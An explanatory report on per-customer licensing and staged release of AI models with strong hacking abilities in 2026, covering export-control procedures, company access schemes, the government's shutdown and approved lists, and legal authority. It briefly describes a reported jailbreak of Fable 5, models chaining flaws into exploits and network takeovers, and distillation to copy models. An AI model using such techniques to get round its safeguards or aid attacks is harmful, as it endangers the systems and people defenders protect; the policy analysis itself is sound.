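# Per-customer licensing for the staged release of dangerous AI capabilities

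## How customer-by-customer approval works

Per-customer licensing requires each customer to get approval by name before using a particular product. Governments have long applied it to exports of sensitive goods, and in June 2026 the United States applied it to an AI model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, then the company's newest model, The Information reported. About 20 companies had approval when the preview opened, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

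The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A firm that wants to send a controlled radar to a foreign buyer tells BIS who the buyer is and what the radar is for, then waits for a decision. GPT-5.6 customers, by contrast, got hosted access, meaning they used an app or a programming interface (API) to send requests to a model that stayed on the provider's or a cloud company's servers.

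### Why release a model in stages

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if misused. The most important example in 2026 was finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Large programs contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, and whoever finds one can write an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to crash a machine, steal data or take control.

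The AI company Anthropic described several such finds in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. One flaw had been in place for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, though nobody was defending that network.

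The same report of a flaw can help a maintainer fix it or a criminal break in. Refusals and filters separate the two only roughly, so a developer who wants to help maintainers has reason to control who gets the model first. Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and to wider groups later, as people check or reduce the risks.

The argument for it rests on a difference in length between two chains of work. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, turn this into a game in which each side tries one step a week and succeeds with probability κ. A step then takes 1/κ weeks on average, and a chain takes the sum of its steps. For Mythos Preview they put κ at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing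 an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it, with one further week for shipping. If both sides get the model on the same day, the averages are:

- attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks to a working exploit
- defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks to a shipped patch, and about nine more until all users have installed it.

If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the first sum becomes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or nearly 12 weeks, and the patch comes out before the exploit. Withholding the new model from everyone gives the defender no such lead, because both sides then use the older model.

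In the full game, which has two flaws, the best period of exclusive access for defenders is 24 weeks, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact length, because the probabilities are estimates by five language-model "experts" reading benchmark scores, Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves, and the best period halves to 12 weeks when there is only one flaw.

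There is also some evidence from practice. Mosk compared the firms that got Mythos Preview early with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Much of that fall comes from the larger number of disclosures, since the number of exploited flaws did not change. Publishing more flaws could have given attackers new openings, but Mosk finds no sign that it did. Anthropic picked the firms, which limits the comparison, and the data do not show whether users installed the patches.

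### Staged release from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI tried a small-scale version of customer-by-customer approval in 2019, in response to a different risk. When it announced the text generator GPT-2 that February, it published only the smallest of four versions, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and flood social media with abuse. It released the other three in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the gaps left time to study each model before releasing the next. Meanwhile, OpenAI let four universities and institutes study the larger versions early, under a signed non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Each arrangement took long negotiation.

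OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. Students at two universities independently rebuilt the model without waiting for OpenAI to release it, and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could do the same whatever OpenAI withheld.

After publishing a version of GPT-2, OpenAI also had no further control over it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) therefore classes GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" and proposes structured access instead, in which the model stays on a server and users get limited access to it without receiving a copy. This requires controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) and controls on copying and modification, since a user who can rebuild the model can ignore the rules on use. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered only to approved users through an interface. OpenAI allowed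 some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

Keeping a model on a server restricts access only as long as its weights stay there. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service.

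Later proposals paid more attention to who should get access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out "differential access", a strategy of shaping access so cyber defenders gain more than attackers. The strategy ranges from actively promoting low-risk tools to "deny by default", under which only a few closely vetted defenders may use the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's April 2026 programme closely resembled "deny by default", with twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.

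In all of these cases the developer drew up the list. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about the earlier release proposals and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead. When it appeared in October, the US government had already approved individual customers for GPT-5.6.

### The steps of a licence

A licensing system starts with a definition of the controlled item. Exporters match their goods to technical descriptions on a control list, and BIS checks the match. For AI models, an executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmarking process. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence. A hospital or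 a bank cannot look up a classified threshold, so it will learn from the provider that a model is controlled.

The next step is an application that identifies the item, the purpose and the end user (the person or organisation that will ultimately use the item, as distinct from a buyer or middleman).

BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* sets out the order of review. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS approves it, gives notice that it intends to refuse it, returns it, or refers it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State. These have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that makes no recommendation by then is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency bodies and can reach the President. BIS must settle a case or pass it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting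 for the applicant's answers, checking the recipient abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government.

The end user may also have to sign an undertaking, usually an end-user certificate, which states who will use the item and for what, and promises that nobody will pass it on without permission. Officials can then attach conditions to the licence. Reviewing officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that good conditions take considerable effort to write (*Export Controls*, 2025). Many conditions concern technology bound for China.

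An end-use check is an official visit to the end user, either before the licence is granted (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). If a check finds a problem, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can investigate and seek criminal or administrative penalties. BIS and other departments can also put a firm on the Entity List, a public list of parties whose access to US exports the government restricts.

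In the last step, the item is released from control and no longer needs approval. GPT-5.6 reached this step within weeks. The government lifted its restrictions on the model in July after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A hypothetical hospital network shows how the steps would fit together for a model. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's data and demand payment, attack hospitals daily. The security team of a network of nine hospitals wants to search its patient-record system for flaws before such a gang does. The model it wants is above the threshold, so the team applies through the provider and names its staff, the hospitals' owners and the software it will test. Officials check that the network is what it claims to be and ask how the team protects its passwords. The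 head of security signs a statement that only eleven named employees will use the model, and only on the hospitals' own systems. The government approves the application on condition that the provider keeps logs and that the outside contractor who covers the night shift has no login. In the third month, the provider notices night-time requests about factory software that no hospital runs. The contractor made them with a borrowed password. The provider closes that account, and the government warns the network that it will lose its approval if this happens again. By the next year, comparable models are on open sale, so the government drops the requirement and the hospitals become ordinary customers.

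### Machines, hosted models and copied weights

Export officials designed most of these steps for goods that the seller hands over to the buyer. A hosted model differs from a machine tool or a radar in nearly every way that matters for control.

| | Shipped machine | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone recall it? | Only with the holder's help, or by seizure | Yes, the provider can close an account at once |
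| Can anyone see its use? | Only during a visit | The provider can see requests and answers, but not what the customer does with them |
| Can the customer copy it? | With difficulty: it takes parts, skill and a factory | The model stays on the server, but answers are easy to copy |
| How many users are there? | A few operators at one site | Anyone with a login, and possibly customers of the customer |
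| How long does it stay valuable? | Often years | Often months, until rivals catch up |

A supplier can revoke access to a model in an evening, far faster than an exporter could recover a shipment of machine tools. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which DW reported had been released just three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it had to disable both models for every customer. The order covered only foreign nationals, so the episode also shows that a recall can cut off more customers than it was meant to.

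A provider can also monitor its customers more closely than an inspector can monitor a factory with yearly visits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes classifiers, which are programs that screen each answer as the model produces it, and reviews that check for patterns of misuse across an account's conversations. But the provider can't track an exploit after the customer saves it to a disk.

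A customer can also copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method known as distillation. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests as one defence. Quotas slow the copying, but they also slow honest customers who have a lot of code to check.

A 90-day review could use up much of the head start it is meant to protect. The UK institute put the two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind their US counterparts in cyber work, Mosk reports. American rivals moved faster. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, as competitive with it on a test of exploit writing.

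Copied weights fit neither column of the table. As with a shipped machine, the provider cannot recall a file on the customer's own computers or monitor its use. But weights cost almost nothing to duplicate, and copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the licensed copy cannot tell whether there is another. Shevlane points out that the holder can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. A licence for weights would therefore depend almost entirely on the holder's promise and computer security. Theft from the provider does similar damage, because the thief can use the weights without anyone's approval.

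### Three tests

Three tests help to judge a scheme of this kind: enforceability, capacity and resistance to diversion.

Enforceability is the ability to keep out unapproved customers, detect when approved ones break their conditions, and revoke their access. Hosted access does well on the technical side, but the provider still needs to know which accounts to close, and a government needs legal authority to require the closures.

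Officials can discuss 20 companies around one table. A government can also review tens of thousands of cases individually, as BIS did with 37,943 export applications in 2023, according to GAO, but BIS has a permanent staff and an established procedure. Demand for a useful model could grow quickly. Outside researchers got no access to Mythos Preview, and by Mosk's count, about 7,200 people and teams outside the software vendors earned credit for finding at least one flaw in 2024. Each of them might reasonably apply, and hospitals and banks could add to that number.

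Diversion means passing a controlled item, or its benefits, to an unapproved user or use. In exports, this usually means shipping goods on to a second address. With a hosted model, it can mean a contractor using a borrowed password, a reseller lending out its account, a customer emailing a working exploit to someone else, or a rival model being trained on the hosted model's answers. The provider has a fair chance of detecting the first two in its logs, but very little chance of detecting the emailed exploit, because it leaves through the customer's own mail server.

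## The approved-customer lists for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were already vetting customers for security work before the US government intervened. Between 12 June and 9 July 2026, the government forced two Anthropic models offline, approved more than 100 organisations to use one of them, reviewed a list of about 20 customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and then lifted all these restrictions.

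### Company-run schemes, February to June

OpenAI began on 5 February with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, because its filters were hindering legitimate security work. People who verified their identity got fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also describes an invite-only programme for security teams that needed a more permissive model.

On 7 April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a closed list of organisations. The list comprised the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and had no plans to put the model on general sale. It was discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials at the time, but it chose the partners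 itself.

A week later OpenAI took the opposite approach and opened its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria and automated identity checks to replace manual decisions as far as possible. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

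OpenAI still kept a shorter list for its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it gave only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might limit access for customers who came through another company's platform, since it would know less about who they were and what they were doing.

By 7 May the scheme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in a popular web framework:

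- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw, and may offer a tool that checks for vulnerable versions.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit for a test environment, but declines to run it against a live system.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for running it against a live system, and tries the tool out by breaking into a local test service.

OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure and checked them more strictly. It had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A customer's level in this scheme therefore determined which requests the model would carry out, whereas Glasswing determined only whether an organisation had access to Mythos Preview.

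Anthropic also expanded its list on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause catastrophic damage if attackers got into it. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

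In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even after the expansion, its list covered at most about one in a thousand of them.

### The executive order and the June shutdown

President Trump signed the executive order on AI models on the day Glasswing expanded. The order invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Agencies had until August to work out a procedure.

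Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which are compulsory. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and a closely related but weaker model for the general public, Fable 5, which it had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell a single firm that it needs a licence for particular items or transactions. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

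The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore also lost access.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had not taken them seriously. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's description.

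Formally, this was traditional per-customer licensing. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans while applying for licences for its foreign customers. But it could not block only foreign users on short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. Whereas an exporter of machine tools knows which country a shipment is going to, Anthropic would have had to determine the citizenship of every user, including the foreign staff of its American customers, in the one evening it had.

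The shutdown did not affect Anthropic's other models. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that 200 firms kept their access to Mythos through Glasswing. Other security teams lost new models they had planned around. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the ban.

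Lutnick's letter set out how to apply for a licence, but the position changed through negotiation. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily.

### Two lists on 26 June

The talks led to a second letter on 26 June, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the "trusted partners" named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

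This single decision exempted every organisation on the list. It avoided the problem that had caused the shutdown because each approval covered an organisation and its foreign staff together, so Anthropic only needed to know which organisation an account belonged to. Everyone outside the annex still needed a licence, and Axios noted that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". For a few days, the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 while Fable 5, the weaker model, stayed offline.

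The published accounts do not explain how officials compiled the annex. One possible clue is Semafor's report that the government had been worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic's Glasswing list for the earlier Mythos Preview had about 200 members in many countries. The government's list for Mythos 5 was about half as long and entirely American.

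GPT-5.6 reached its first customers on the same day by a less formal route. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. A source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The White House had already seen what the model could do, and Lutnick discussed it with Sam Altman two days before the preview. According to the same source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

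Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. It is hard to know how free the choice was, because officials had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier.

OpenAI sent the government a list of customer names and got feedback on it. Its executives could not say how the White House was approving customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. They expected to add more customers the following week, including some international partners.

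AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name any of the roughly 20 companies on the first list. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that OpenAI did not disclose what kinds of organisation they were. The restriction applied to all three GPT-5.6 models, so businesses that wanted Luna, the fastest and cheapest, for routine work had to wait along with those that wanted Sol for security research.

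Public descriptions of the arrangement differ on who chose the customers. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government". Altman's memo to staff and the executives' briefing both referred to government approval. Most likely, OpenAI nominated its customers and officials could object.

### The end of the restrictions

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that it would begin restoring access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Lutnick confirmed the change on X, where he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

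Fable 5 went back to the general public, but Mythos 5 apparently did not. A week later, InternetUA's *OpenAI відкриває доступ до GPT-5.6 після погодження з урядом США* (2026) described Anthropic's most powerful model as still limited to certain organisations in the United States. If so, the customer list stayed in place after the licence requirement that produced it had ended. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, having written in early June that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough to put models of this class on general sale.

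GPT-5.6 took a little longer. InternetUA reports that the Commerce Department tested it further and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer officials' questions. On the evening of 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch and began expanding the preview worldwide, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026). All three models became generally available on 9 July. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process.

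### The White House's role from July onwards

The government's role in choosing customers seemed likely to outlast these two models. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future limited releases. The decisions would run through Gold Eagle, a programme the administration had launched that week to find and fix software flaws with private companies.

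A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve releases, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is very hard to reconcile with Lutnick's letter of 26 June on Mythos 5, which listed the approved organisations and kept the licence requirement for everyone else. The denial fits GPT-5.6 better, because OpenAI had agreed to a request and was not under a licensing order. The claim that officials would choose the customers for later models rests on anonymous sources, and the official's statement directly contradicts it.

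CNBC's report also shows that restricting American models may only briefly delay the spread of similar capabilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on the same day, three weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview opened. It performed nearly as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and beat them on at least one independent test. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

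Meanwhile, officials were still writing the procedure that the June order had called for. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that at the end of July it was unclear what would count as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether it would be voluntary. After the White House met large technology companies on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. Developers publish the weights of open models, so nobody could keep a customer list for them anyway. The exemption will matter more as open models catch up with the restricted ones.

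The White House finalised the framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

By September companies were competing for a place in a "trusted partner" programme, which gives members access to the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In June, Lutnick's second letter and OpenAI's announcement had both used "trusted partners" to mean the customers of a single model, but the phrase now referred to a standing group.

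The companies continued to run their own schemes. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single list with three levels of access and invited security teams to apply for the one that suited their work. Every level includes Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same family. The Glasswing members moved into a level called Specialized Access. The new system resembled OpenAI's design from the spring, in which a defender applies and the company checks the applicant. Anthropic's announcement did not mention any government role.

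### List sizes and delays

The four lists differed enormously in size, and the two that the government helped to draw up were much smaller than OpenAI's own scheme.

| List | Opened | Who chose | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | 5 February, expanded 14 April | OpenAI, mostly through identity checks | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| Project Glasswing (Mythos Preview) | 7 April, expanded 2 June | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, then about 200 |
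| Mythos 5 | 26 June | Commerce Department | More than 100 organisations |
| GPT-5.6 preview | 26 June | OpenAI proposed, the government gave feedback | About 20 organisations at first |

The delays were much shorter than the 90 days that BIS may spend on an export licence. Mythos 5 was unavailable for 14 days before the government let the first organisations use it again. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. GPT-5.6 became available to the general public 13 days after the first approved customers got it.

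That last figure leaves out the time before the preview. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so the government was involved for at least 27 days before it cleared one family of models from a cooperating company. That is close to the 30 days mentioned in the executive order.

A 13-day preview does little for defenders. By the averages Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview, a defender needs about ten weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch. Most of the approved companies would still have been looking for their first flaw when GPT-5.6 became generally available. By contrast, Project Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for 13 weeks before the public could use the comparable GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 preview makes more sense as time for officials to test the model and for OpenAI to adjust its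 safeguards, and neither purpose depends much on which 20 companies are on the list.

The public cannot check how well the selection worked, because it does not know who the first GPT-5.6 customers were, which organisations were in Lutnick's annex, or what standard officials applied to either list. OpenAI's executives mentioned feedback on the names they sent, but did not say how many, if any, were refused. Officials may have examined every company closely or accepted the whole list unchanged.

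## Legal authority, penalties and withdrawal of access

A US export licence requirement applies only when both the item and the transaction are covered. The item must be a commodity, software or "technology" subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The transaction must be an export (including a deemed export), a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Lawyers dispute whether either condition is met when a programmer in Toronto sends a question to a model on an American server.

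### The two grounds in the 12 June letter

Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter to Anthropic. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific transactions, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

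Section 4817 suits a new technology, but Congress attached a procedure to it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo and three other House members asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the required interagency and public-notice process before treating the two models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of the question at a House hearing in July, when he said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The disagreement is about whether the department can impose an interim control without the steps that a permanent one needs.

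Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for such broad coverage. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis.

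Is-informed letters are usually much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used them to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. Such a letter does not affect the rest of the exporter's business.

Section 744.22 gives little support for a worldwide control, although there is a good practical reason to want one. An intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country, so a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade.

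It is also unclear whether a model is a controlled item. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not identify what Anthropic's models were necessary for. Weights are an easier case. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list therefore has no entry specifically for weights, which are what a thief or a foreign laboratory would most want.

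Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Other developers would then know in advance whether their models were likely to need a licence.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

For years BIS told companies that remote use was not an export. It concluded in January 2009 that selling computing power over a network fell outside the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown counts three such advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. All three were still on the BIS website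 in June 2026, and the industry had relied on them widely.

Access to Fable 5 fits this description closely, because the user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as a "release" of it. Without a release there is no deemed export, so on this reading Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals inside the United States.

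The government could reply that access is equivalent to release because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that a computer can run but people can hardly read. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If that kind of extraction does not create a release, distillation probably does not either.

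The comparison is imperfect because distillation copies a model's abilities without recovering its weights. Still, if "export" were defined to include every service that someone could imitate by studying its output, it would cover much ordinary online software.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whose theory the essay discusses, offers a better argument for the government. He suggests treating the model's answers, rather than the model, as the technology. Suppose a foreign engineer asks a model how to make a controlled radar component, and the answer contains information necessary to build one. The provider has plainly released that answer to the engineer, even though the model stayed on the provider's server. The old BIS opinions do not rule out this theory, because they protected remote use only where the user received no controlled technology.

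But Rozenshtein's theory supports a different rule from the one Lutnick imposed. That rule would require a licence only for certain answers, so a foreign customer could still use the model to translate emails. A provider would comply by filtering answers, and would need a list of approved customers only for the dangerous topics. Lutnick's letter named two whole models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

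Anthropic might have had its own defence, because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software and Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. But this defence is in tension with the argument about remote access. If customers never received the model, it is hard to argue that Anthropic had disseminated it.

Sanctions law would cover hosted services more easily. The Treasury already bans supplying some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that Act forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

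### The November chip rule and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS addressed remote access to chips in November 2026 without declaring remote use an export. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries on chips they could not legally buy. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, added up across linked data centres.

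The licence covers the shipment of the chip, and whether the exporter needs one depends on who rents the chip. Data centres that already served renters who trigger the requirement have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can make this threat because the centres will want more American chips. The method would not work for a model like Mythos 5 on a server in the United States, because nobody has to export a chip to run it.

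Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would require foreign entities to have a BIS licence before using controlled items through a cloud network or similar system, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. The House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

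Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill would settle whether BIS can regulate remote access to controlled items, but BIS would still have to establish that a model is a controlled item.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

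The one known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion described a "contractual right and license" to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also made the argument about informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

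A week later, Lutnick wrote on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That left no order to vacate. Courts generally dismiss a case as moot once the dispute has ended, though they sometimes make an exception if the government could easily repeat its action. There is no public sign of a ruling since.

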